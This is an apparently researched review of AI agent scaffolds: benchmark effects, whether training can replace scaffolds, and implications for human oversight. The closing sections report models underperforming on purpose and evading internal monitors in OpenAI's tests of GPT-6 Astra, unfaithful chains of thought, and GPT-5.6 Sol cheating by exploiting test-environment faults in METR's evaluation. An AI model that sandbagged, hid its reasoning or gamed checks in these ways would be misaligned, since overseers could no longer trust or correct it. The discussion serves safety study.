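A single setting can make a model work poorly with a scaffold. DeepSeek V4 Flash writes very long reasoning at its highest effort setting, and MLEvolve calls the model separately for each step of its search. On ten competitions, lowering the effort raised the average number of programs MLEvolve tried per run from 18.5 to 62.8, and its medal rate from 0% to 25%. Brilliantov and colleagues found this while tuning the rival systems, and they used the better setting in the main comparison. They also fixed faults that had stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working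 with GLM 5.2. They still knew their own agent, Malena, best, so some of its lead could come from better tuning.

The models may also have seen solutions to these public competitions during pretraining. NatureBench, where agents try to beat results from recent scientific papers, is a partial check on this. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result in 21.7% of runs, AiScientist in 17.5% and MLEvolve in 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist were nearly equal, at 26.7% and 27.1%, and MLEvolve reached 11.7%.

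Evidence from software repair is similar. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, Sghaier and colleagues analyzed 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds and found no significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same.

### Access, knowledge, control and context

The Mac results and the machine-learning results seem to conflict because the simplest scaffold in each study supplied very different things. Malena, the simplest scaffold in the machine-learning study, can already run commands and edit files. The simplest Mac scaffold offers only a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. OpenClaw adds the command line, which probably gave Claude most of its gain and which Malena has from the start.

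The effect of task knowledge also varied. The skills in OpenClaw seem to have helped, at least in comparison with Agent S3. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave Malena eight skills, its medal rate on 14 competitions went from 40.3% to 38.1%, which is not a significant change. Their skills were general advice, such as getting a simple solution working before training a large model. Such advice probably appears many times in a strong model's training data. The exact steps for changing something in a particular Mac application are much rarer in ordinary text, so a skill that contains them is more likely to give the model new information.

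The search rules in the machine-learning study are control logic, which is code that decides what happens next. They didn't help, but Rodionov found a case in which a much simpler rule did. He compared a general agent built on OpenAI's Codex, which used the same code and prompts in every environment, with a version he built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised version scored higher, even though it had no extra information about the rules of the games.

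To find out why, Rodionov took a single decision away from the model. When a game ends in failure, the player has to send a RESET command to continue. The general agent's instructions already explained this. In the new version, a script sent the command automatically, and the model was no longer supposed to send it. If $S$ stands for the average score, the share of the gap that this change closed is

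$$\frac{S_{\text{scripted reset}} - S_{\text{general}}}{S_{\text{specialised}} - S_{\text{general}}}$$

and it came to roughly 34% to 60%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. If the general agent had scored 40 and the specialised one 50, for example, the script alone would have brought the score to between 43.4 and 46.

The model already had the information it needed, so it must have used that information unreliably. After a failed game, the one obvious next move is to reset, and a script does this every time. A search rule has to make a less obvious choice, such as which of ten unfinished programs deserves another day of work. That choice takes judgement, and a strong model that has read all ten may make it better than a formula.

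Rodionov also improved the general agent with a single sentence that encouraged the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. The script then reminded the model of the goal and told it to continue. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort settings each. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling. The agents with higher game scores also used more tokens, and Rodionov couldn't determine how much of the gain came from better control and how much from extra computation. The same caveat applies to the scripted resets.

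More information doesn't always help either. In another experiment, Rodionov let the agent solve seven practice mazes before the one that counted. Practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one effort setting and had mixed effects at a higher one.

Context handling had the largest effect on a strong model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in a second scaffold that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The Foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

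The difference in ability may be smaller than it looks because the benchmark squares the agent's efficiency. An agent that finished every level but needed 26% more actions than the human would score $(1/1.26)^2 \approx 63\%$. So Astra could have scored 62.7% by finishing most of the games but repeating some exploration whose results it no longer had in view, rather than by failing a third of them.

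Losing context did less damage in the machine-learning study. Brilliantov and colleagues limited Malena's context to 64,000 tokens instead of one million, so the scaffold had to summarise the session an average of 9.5 times per run. The medal rate on ten competitions fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, which could be chance with only 40 runs of each version. A coding agent can look up its programs and results in files. An agent in an unfamiliar game has learned the rules only from its own earlier moves, so a poor summary can do serious damage. This could explain why context handling mattered so much more for Astra, although nobody has tested both kinds of task with the same model.

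### What does a solved task cost?

Two scaffolds with similar scores can still differ in how many tokens they use per solved task. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They divided all the tokens a scaffold used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved.

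| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. With 50 tasks, the confidence interval for the largest difference in success runs from 0 to 18 points, so the small differences don't show that the scaffolds are equally good. A separate breakdown of outcomes in the same paper gives slightly lower counts of solved tasks for some model-scaffold pairs, which would make the largest difference 10 points.

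The factor of 40 is also doubtful because Goose's total probably leaves out most of the earlier conversation that the scaffold resends at every turn. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands include this text as cached tokens, but Goose reports only a single total with no breakdown. With Qwen, that total works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or roughly 750 per turn, compared with about 26,000 per turn for OpenCode. An agent that resends its instructions and history at every turn could hardly fit them into 750 tokens. Vats and Golev acknowledge that accounting may explain part of the gap but consider the ratio robust. OpenHands and OpenCode count tokens in the same way, and their token use differs by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

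Token counts are also an imperfect measure of price, because providers usually charge much less for cached tokens. In the machine-learning study, Brilliantov and colleagues assumed that cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. Even with that discount, they estimated that a 24-hour run with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12 in model fees for Malena, the simplest scaffold, and $1.95 for AiScientist. Malena cost more because it resends its whole growing session at every turn, while AiScientist starts shorter conversations for parts of the work. Renting the graphics processor for those 24 hours cost between $24 and $85, so the extra fees matter less for this kind of work than they would for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model.

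## Can training make the scaffold unnecessary?

A scaffold adds text, code and often extra model calls to every task, so developers could save a lot if the model learned to work without one. Researchers disagree about how much of the scaffold training can replace.

### Three views of the scaffold's future

Some researchers expect scaffolds to be temporary, often citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Brilliantov and colleagues apply this argument to agents, suggesting that "post-training ate the harness", where post-training means the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining. On this view, a model that has practised on enough coding sessions can choose what to try next, recover from a failed step and decide when to stop, so a scaffold no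 longer has to.

They offer this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the gain from moving a model from a chat to a coding session should depend more on how much agent training the model has had than on its size. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies rarely disclose how much of that training each model received. Sutton's general methods included search as well as learning, so his essay is a stronger argument against hand-written strategies than against scaffolds that run a search.

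*Training with Harnesses* (2026) similarly describes the scaffold as essential during training but "redundant or even counterproductive" afterwards. In one legal task, a trained model had learned to compare possible criminal charges carefully. Putting its old scaffold back steered it towards obvious but wrong charges.

Other researchers expect models to keep performing better with scaffolds. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, argue that a scaffold gives a model "a profound gain in representational power" that a model of the same size can't acquire through imitation. Li and colleagues' method fits this view, since it improves only the scaffold's code, not the model.

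A third group wants to train the model and scaffold together. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) say developers should treat a good scaffold as "an explicit part of the post-training recipe" instead of adding it afterward.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because a scaffold does several jobs and a model may be able to take over only some of them.

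### Withdrawing a scaffold in stages

Internalisation means training a model to do without the scaffold what it first did only with it. To test for it, researchers need three scores. Let $S(\theta, s)$ be the score of a model with weights $\theta$ in scaffold $s$. If $\theta$ has trained with the full scaffold and $\theta_0$ has had similar training without it, then

$$D = S(\theta, \text{full}) - S(\theta, \text{thin}), \qquad B = S(\theta, \text{thin}) - S(\theta_0, \text{thin})$$

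$D$ measures how much the trained model still depends on the scaffold, and $B$ measures how much the model gained from training with the scaffold. A model has internalised the scaffold only if $D$ is near zero and $B$ is positive. A low $D$ isn't enough, because a model that fails every task with or without the scaffold also has a $D$ of zero.

Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, trained agents to answer questions about code repositories, which the agents could search and read but not change. Their scaffold had four levels, each of which kept everything in the one before:

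1. Tools for searching and reading, with safeguards on their use.
2. State tracking, which adds a record of progress and a warning about repeated actions.
3. A workflow, which tells the model to locate the relevant code, read it, connect the evidence and then answer.
4. Verification, which checks a draft answer and can send the model back to repair it.

The demonstrations were recordings of GPT-5.5 answering 464 training questions at all four levels of scaffolding. A model that only imitates them learns to keep searching after a verifier rejects its draft, but not to detect a weak draft by itself. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the recordings so that the model had to write out such judgements before acting. They trained it first on recordings from the full scaffold, then added recordings made without verification, then without the workflow, and finally without state tracking.

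The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-9B on two sets of questions. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, so these are not success rates.

| Training | SWE-QA: tools only | SWE-QA: full scaffold | SWE-QA-Pro: tools only | SWE-QA-Pro: full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 59.9 | 66.8 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| Full-scaffold recordings | 72.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| The same, then two stages of withdrawal | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
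| Tools-only recordings | 72.5 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 76.7 |

Dependence on the scaffold, $D$, almost disappeared. On SWE-QA, it fell from 6.9 points before training to 3.7 after the first stage and −0.6 after two stages of withdrawal. The third stage of withdrawal brought no further gain on SWE-QA.

The benefit of having trained with the scaffold is much less clear. $B$, the gain over the model trained on tools-only recordings alone, is 4.5 points on SWE-QA but 0.2 on SWE-QA-Pro. For a 35-billion-parameter model, the gains are 0.5 and 2.2. The models that went through withdrawal also received more training, and each result comes from a single training run, so the scaffold itself may have contributed little. The larger model also had little to learn from the scaffold on SWE-QA, since before any training on the task it scored 78.1 with tools alone and 76.2 with the full scaffold.

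Trained instead by plain imitation of complete full-scaffold recordings, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 62.2 on SWE-QA in that scaffold but only 16.5 with tools alone, far below its score before training. A model trained the same way on complete tools-only recordings also did badly with tools alone, scoring 32.5, so much of the damage came from the training method rather than from dependence on the scaffold.

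There is more direct evidence that the models learned when to stop. Yang and colleagues gave them fixed situations with only tools-level information and scored their decisions to stop or continue out of 100. The score rose from 64.4 before withdrawal to 87.8 after all three stages.

### Temporary help for reinforcement learning

A scaffold can also help RL get started. When every attempt at a task would otherwise fail, hints from the scaffold can produce a few successes for GRPO to learn from. However, a model that always has hints may come to rely on them.

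*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supplies the hints as short written skills and adjusts them as the model improves. After each round of attempts, the system compares the successes and failures on each task, and a separate model edits the skills. It adds concrete guidance where the agent rarely succeeds, revises it where results are mixed, and trims it where the agent usually succeeds. The aim is to keep the success rate near 50%, where groups of attempts are most useful to GRPO. The agent gets no skills at test time.

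| Success rate | Trained with skills, tested with them | Trained with skills, tested without | GRPO without skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B model | 79.1% | 80.7% | 67.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7B model | 90.0% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| WebShop, 1.5B model | 59.5% | 56.3% | 52.8% |
| WebShop, 7B model | 78.2% | 78.4% | 57.6% |

Removing the skills made almost no difference in three of the four cases. In the fourth, performance fell by about three points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

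The last column overstates the benefit of the skills because the agents in *PATS* also began with supervised fine-tuning on how to use written skills. With the same fine-tuning but no skills during RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 73.6% on ALFWorld, so the skills account for about 7 of the 13 points in the first row.

A rival method, SkillRL, keeps its skill library at test time, and its agents came to depend on the library. Without it, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 84.8% for the 7-billion-parameter agent and from 71.9% to 47.4% for the smaller one, which left the smaller agent well below plain GRPO.

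The hints that help a model most right away don't necessarily help it learn the most. When Shi and colleagues started RL with a ready-made skill library, the small model finished at 70.2%, compared with 80.7% when the library started empty. Without the option to revise existing skills, it finished at 68.1%, lower than with no skills. Results for both variants differed widely between runs. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model likewise decides which hints to put into the training prompts. Its students beat the corresponding RL baselines on household tasks, search, mathematics and GPU code without hints at test time.

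### Translating a scaffold into demonstrations

A model may learn poorly from a specialised scaffold because the scaffold includes tools that the model won't have later. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) worked around this by turning the scaffold into instructions for a reviewer.

Ye and colleagues first developed a specialised scaffold for each of three kinds of work. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B in a thin scaffold, where its only tool was a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every action before it ran, using a guide based on the specialised scaffold. For example, if Qwen3.5-9B tried to finish a spreadsheet task without checking the result, the reviewer could replace that step with a command to reopen and inspect the file. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the corrected attempts and tested it in the thin scaffold without the reviewer.

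| Success rate, Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | Everyday apps (AppWorld) | Chemistry (USPTO) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thin scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialised scaffold | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained, thin scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

In the chemistry task, the agent has to work out which molecules could react to make a given product. The trained models used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task than the untrained model in its specialised scaffolds. One model trained on all three kinds of work averaged 35.8%, so combining the skills in a single set of weights reduced performance.

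This comparison doesn't test the trained model in the specialised scaffold, so $D$ is unknown. The trained model could still have done better with the scaffold, especially in chemistry. The tests were also small, with 100 spreadsheet tasks and a single run, so the five-point lead over the specialised scaffold on spreadsheets could be due to chance.

The controls are more informative. All of the following models trained for the chemistry task and then worked in the thin scaffold:

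| Source of the training examples | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol working alone in the thin scaffold | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol working in the specialised scaffold | 3% |
| Qwen's attempts, reviewed without a guide | 11% |
| Qwen's attempts, reviewed by a model that knew the answer | 15% |
| Qwen's attempts, reviewed with the guide | 30% |

Training the student to copy a stronger model didn't help. Training it to copy that model in the specialised scaffold made things worse, because the student kept calling tools that no longer existed. When the reviewer knew the answer, 98.6% of the training attempts succeeded, but the student learned little from them that applied to new molecules.

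Ye and colleagues conclude that models learn procedures more easily than specialist knowledge. The scaffolds for spreadsheets and everyday apps consisted mostly of instructions to inspect, edit and check. The chemistry scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions, and the trained model still fell eight points short on chemistry tasks.

Their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol fit this explanation. Without any training, adding the specialised scaffold raised its success rate from 50% to 66% in chemistry, but made little difference on spreadsheets (83% to 84%) or in everyday apps (96.4% to 94.6%). A strong model may already know the procedures and still benefit from specialist help. But Ye and colleagues had developed these scaffolds for the much weaker Qwen model, so scaffolds made for GPT-5.6 Sol might have helped more.

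### A search that a single pass can't reproduce

Gai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why some scaffolds should be hard to replace with training. Their example uses a graph, which is a set of $N$ points with one-way arrows between some of them. The problem is to determine whether the arrows lead from a starting point $s$ to a target $t$.

Checking a single arrow is trivial. It takes one lookup in a table $A$, where $A_{uv} = 1$ if there is an arrow from $u$ to $v$. A scaffold can use such lookups to run a breadth-first search:

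1. Mark $s$ as reached.
2. Take a reached point that the search hasn't examined yet, look up its arrows, and mark every point they lead to.
3. Repeat until $t$ is marked or there are no more points to examine.

This takes at most $N^2$ lookups and roughly one bit of memory per point. The model only has to answer the lookups, while the scaffold keeps the list and chooses the next lookup.

Now suppose that a model has to answer the whole question itself from the table, in one reply with little or no written reasoning. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers however large its input is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, theorists can therefore simulate it with a circuit in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These circuits have constant depth, a size that grows only polynomially with the input, and gates that can take a majority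 vote. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, which contains the problems that a machine can solve by guessing with a very small working memory. Most theorists believe that

$$\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$$

although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every graph, whatever its training.

A short piece of written reasoning doesn't change this. Let $n$ be the length of the input. If the model can choose from $k$ tokens and writes $c \log_2 n$ of them, the number of texts it could write is

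$$k^{\,c \log_2 n} = n^{\,c \log_2 k}$$

which is still only polynomial in $n$. A circuit could check all of those texts at once with just two more layers, so the model stays in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

This argument fails for longer reasoning, because there are $k^n$ possible texts of length $n$, far too many for such a circuit to check. A model can also use its own text in place of the scaffold's memory, writing down which points it has reached and examining them one at a time. For a graph with 1,000 points, the table has a million entries, so $\log_2 n$ is about 20. The theorem covers reasoning of a few times 20 tokens, whereas a full search could take up to a million lookups. Current agents often write thousands of tokens, so the practical question is whether they can carry out a long search reliably and at a reasonable cost.

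The theorem also assumes that the model replies only once. A computer-use agent in a thin scaffold makes many calls and can save notes to a file, so it could run this search without any search code in the scaffold. The result is a good reason to keep a loop and some form of memory, but a much weaker reason to keep a hand-written strategy.

Gai and colleagues looked for the same limit in practice, using Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The original model solved about 31% of the problems on its own. Their largest scaffold solved 43.6% by sampling 64 solutions and merging them four at a time until one was left, which took $64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85$ model calls. Models of the same size that learned to reproduce such transcripts in a single reply levelled off near 36%, so they gained less than half as much as the scaffold did.

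Adjusting more of the model's weights during training added only 2.2 points, while moving to a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. But the larger model was probably better at mathematics from the start, so this doesn't prove that it learned the search. Gai and colleagues also switched off the model's extended reasoning and trained it only by imitation. A model trained with RL and allowed to reason at length might have learned more.

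Simpler scaffolds were easier to learn. On a bracket-matching task, a small network matched a scaffold that deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again, at least on the kind of sequences it had trained on. It couldn't match a scaffold that used estimates of success to decide when to backtrack.

They also tested QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained with RL to write mathematical proofs. Scaffolds with up to seven calls brought no clear improvement. One with 40 calls helped, but its full transcript would have been more than five times as long as the context available for training. So a larger scaffold can still help after thorough training has made a small one redundant, but its transcript may be too long to imitate directly.

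### Training can also tie a model to its scaffold

In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run a simulated delivery business, then added different memory systems. They compared GRPO with SUPO, in which the agent summarises its history every eight actions during training and continues from the summary. The table shows hourly profit in the simulation. Every agent used the ReAct loop.

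| Memory added at test time | Before RL | After GRPO | After SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

RL helped in every row of the table. But MemoryBank and OpenClaw, which raised profit before training, lowered it after GRPO. After SUPO, all three of the richer memory systems helped, probably because the model had already practised working from summaries. MAD, a module that uses several agents to reason about a decision, did help after GRPO, raising profit from 5.80 to 7.87 in a simpler agent without the ReAct loop. The differences are fairly small, and the table has no margins of error.

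Kim, Choi and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a helpful scaffold is present during training. They used a version of ALFWorld in which the agent acts through tools. The minimal scaffold described each tool in one line. The richest one explained when each tool would work, listed the tools that were valid at each step, and reminded the agent what it was carrying.

After training, agents with the minimal scaffold did about as well as the others on familiar tools. The researchers then renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into five without changing what they could do. For example, `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. Agents with the minimal scaffold did far worse with the new tools, while richer scaffolds made agents more robust. Adding a rich scaffold only after training worked less well than using one during training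 as well. However, the game's simulator supplied the list of valid tools, and ordinary office software doesn't provide such a list.

Training in one scaffold can still help a model in others. In *Harness-S* (2026), a model trained in one scaffold, with help from several variants of it, also outperformed rival models in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although it scored lower there than in its own scaffold. A study of coding agents by Le and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, was less encouraging. Changing the scaffold at test time affected performance more than the choice of training method did, and training with several scaffolds didn't help in a new, minimal one.

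### Training both at once

If a model adapts to its scaffold, developers could also keep adapting the scaffold to the model. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) does this with two 9-billion-parameter models. An "Engineer" writes the scaffold as a program, and a "Solver" uses it to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld. Both models receive an RL reward when the Solver succeeds.

Training them in long alternating phases raised the success rate from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first phase, but the rate then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find the cause, Wu and colleagues tested the Solver from before and after the steepest drop, with the same earlier scaffold and with no learned scaffold.

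| Solver | No learned scaffold | Same old scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| After the drop | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the old scaffold, success fell by 47.5 points. The Solver lost 34.5 points even without the scaffold, so a growing mismatch between the two explains only the other 13. In one case, the later Solver could clean a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns by itself, but with the old scaffold it ran out of time after 50 turns. A programming error kept the scaffold from registering that the sponge was clean, so it kept sending the Solver back to wash it.

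When the two models trained together, success reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for training only the Solver. But joint training reached only 88.5% without extra measures to coordinate the two models' training, such as giving the Solver three updates for every two of the Engineer's.

The final Solver succeeded in 91.5% of tasks with no learned scaffold and 96.5% with a late version of the Engineer's program. Most of the ability was therefore in the Solver's weights, but adding the scaffold still prevented more than half of the failures that occurred without it.

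Commercial scaffolds are harder to train with because they are large programs that developers would have to rebuild inside their training software. *Polar* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by running RL inside existing scaffolds. It preserves the scaffolds' behaviour because their "value often lies in their engineering details". A model can therefore train in the same scaffold that people will later use it with.

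### What can move into the weights

Training seems to work best for decisions such as what to try next, whether a result needs checking and when to stop. Ye and colleagues tested their trained model without the specialised scaffolds, looking for 28 behaviours that the untrained model had shown only with them. On average, the trained model showed these behaviours in 82% of the relevant tasks. It inspected a spreadsheet before editing it in all 32 relevant tasks, but retrieved every page of a long list of results in only 40% of the tasks that required it.

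Tools have to stay outside the model. After training, the model checked its proposed molecules with RDKit, a chemistry program, in all 60 relevant tasks. Training had put this habit into the weights, but the model still needed RDKit and a command line to run it. Yang and colleagues also left the tools and their safeguards in place at every stage.

Training can replace only part of the scaffold's memory. An agent can learn to keep track of its progress within a task, which is why Yang and colleagues could remove the separate progress record. But earlier training can't include what Dana wrote this morning or which files the agent renamed yesterday, so some software has to store that information and put it back into the model's context. Ye and colleagues likewise say that their method can't fully replace context management and only "narrows what that harness must provide".

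Permissions also have to stay outside the model, because training an agent to ask before it sends an email only makes unapproved emails unlikely. An agent that failed to ask once in a thousand times would send about ten unapproved emails out of 10,000. A mail program that blocks every email the user hasn't approved would stop all ten.

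## What does the choice change for human oversight?

Moving decisions from the scaffold into the model's weights changes what a person supervising the agent can see. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that scaffolded language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because people can read the steps the agents take. He was defending publishing more information about what such agents can do, which some people in AI safety feared would speed up AI development.

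### An argument for readable steps

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A scaffolded agent is made of calls to a language model. Each call does a job that a person can understand and passes on its result in readable text.
2. The worry that AI systems will escape human control comes mainly from training large networks on outcomes alone, which can produce methods that nobody understands or would approve.
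3. A better scaffold lets a weaker model reach the same level of ability, and a weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers.

At a given level of ability, an agent is safer if more of that ability comes from the scaffold. With a scaffold, a person could judge a step in the budget task, such as "rename the March file", on its own before the agent does it. Training on outcomes rewards an agent whenever the final check passes, regardless of the steps the agent took.

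Christiano also worried that if models kept improving while scaffolds stayed poor, someone could later add a good scaffold and cause a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He thought a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much by then, so the gain and the loss would roughly cancel. He was therefore ambivalent about deliberately speeding up agents, but more confident that people handle risks better when they know what agents can do.

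One commenter replied that the fastest way to build capable agents was more end-to-end training in complicated environments, with a little scaffolding that hardly affected performance. This commenter expected the results to be hard to audit and the models' written reasoning to become less faithful. Another pointed out that training is expensive, so someone would usually get a scaffold to work first. Christiano expected end-to-end training to add little. He preferred to train models on what scaffolded agents do, with rewards based on an overseer's judgement of each action instead of its consequences.

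The first commenter was closer to what happened. Commercial agents still write readable reasoning, but their developers also train them with RL on outcomes. The most capable agents use the strongest available models, often in fairly thin scaffolds, whereas Christiano's argument favours weaker models in better scaffolds.

### Goals and plans stored as text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make a related case. Their "language agents" call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The two philosophers argue that this eases three problems:

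- A reward can fail to capture what its designer wants. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack Lego bricks rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply receive the instruction to put the red brick on the blue one.
- An agent can learn the wrong goal from a good reward. One that had trained with many chests and few keys went on collecting keys when it had more than it needed. A language agent would know what the keys are for.
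- People often can't tell why a neural network acts as it does. With a language agent, they can read the plan, and a second model can check it before the agent acts.

To estimate the effect, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people lose control of a human-level AI system, with catastrophic results. It multiplies four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. They cut the first and third by a factor of ten and the second by half:

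$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

With smaller reductions, the result is 0.019 rather than 0.0005. These figures are meant as illustrations, and they depend heavily on the assumed reductions.

All the reductions also assume that the stored text reflects what drives the agent. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, and the original 10% risk applies in that case, the overall risk is $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.02$, about 40 times the 0.05% risk when the assumption holds.

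The main objection also targets this assumption. An agent's file might contain the goal "email the March budget to Dana", while training has given the model a tendency to do whatever passes the check. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the language model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could store a long-term plan only in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

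The first part of that reply no longer fits most computer-use agents, because developers train the models inside scaffolds and put tool definitions in their prompts, which gives the models plenty of information about their role. The weights do usually stay fixed during use, and the notes are usually readable, but a tendency learned in training is already in the weights and can persist without notes.

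Another critic, Yum, objects that if an agent is easier to align, it is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but answers that the original claim covered only the loss of human control.

### How much does the written reasoning reveal?

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to use it.

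In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, so an incomplete explanation can still contain useful evidence.

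OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

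OpenAI also measures how often a model can change its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a certain word. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. For reasoning of similar length, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

End-to-end training can reduce or increase models' control over their own reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which RL with automatically checked rewards reduced this control more than tenfold. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reported that RL and training on model-generated data can increase it. The same paper found that better pretraining and some architecture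 changes help models reason without writing anything down. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

How a model is trained seems to affect how easily its reasoning can be monitored. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes part of the problem to badly specified rewards and lists other possible causes, such as a grader that accidentally sees the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitoring in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, but that doesn't show it would work on a model like Astra.

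Architecture could matter more in the long run. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, letting them do more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves, $v$, and on the share of cases the monitor catches, $d$:

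$$\text{flags} \propto v \times d$$

A fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model has become harder to monitor. For example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 60% of Astra's (invented rates), half as many flags would mean that violations had fallen by only a quarter. However, OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra.

### Plain instructions and outcome rewards

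Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected that giving agents goals in plain language would avoid the problem of bad rewards. That is harder to defend if the model has also been trained on outcomes, because RL can teach it to exploit a faulty checker.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The instructions didn't prevent this behaviour, though the evaluation doesn't show that RL caused it.

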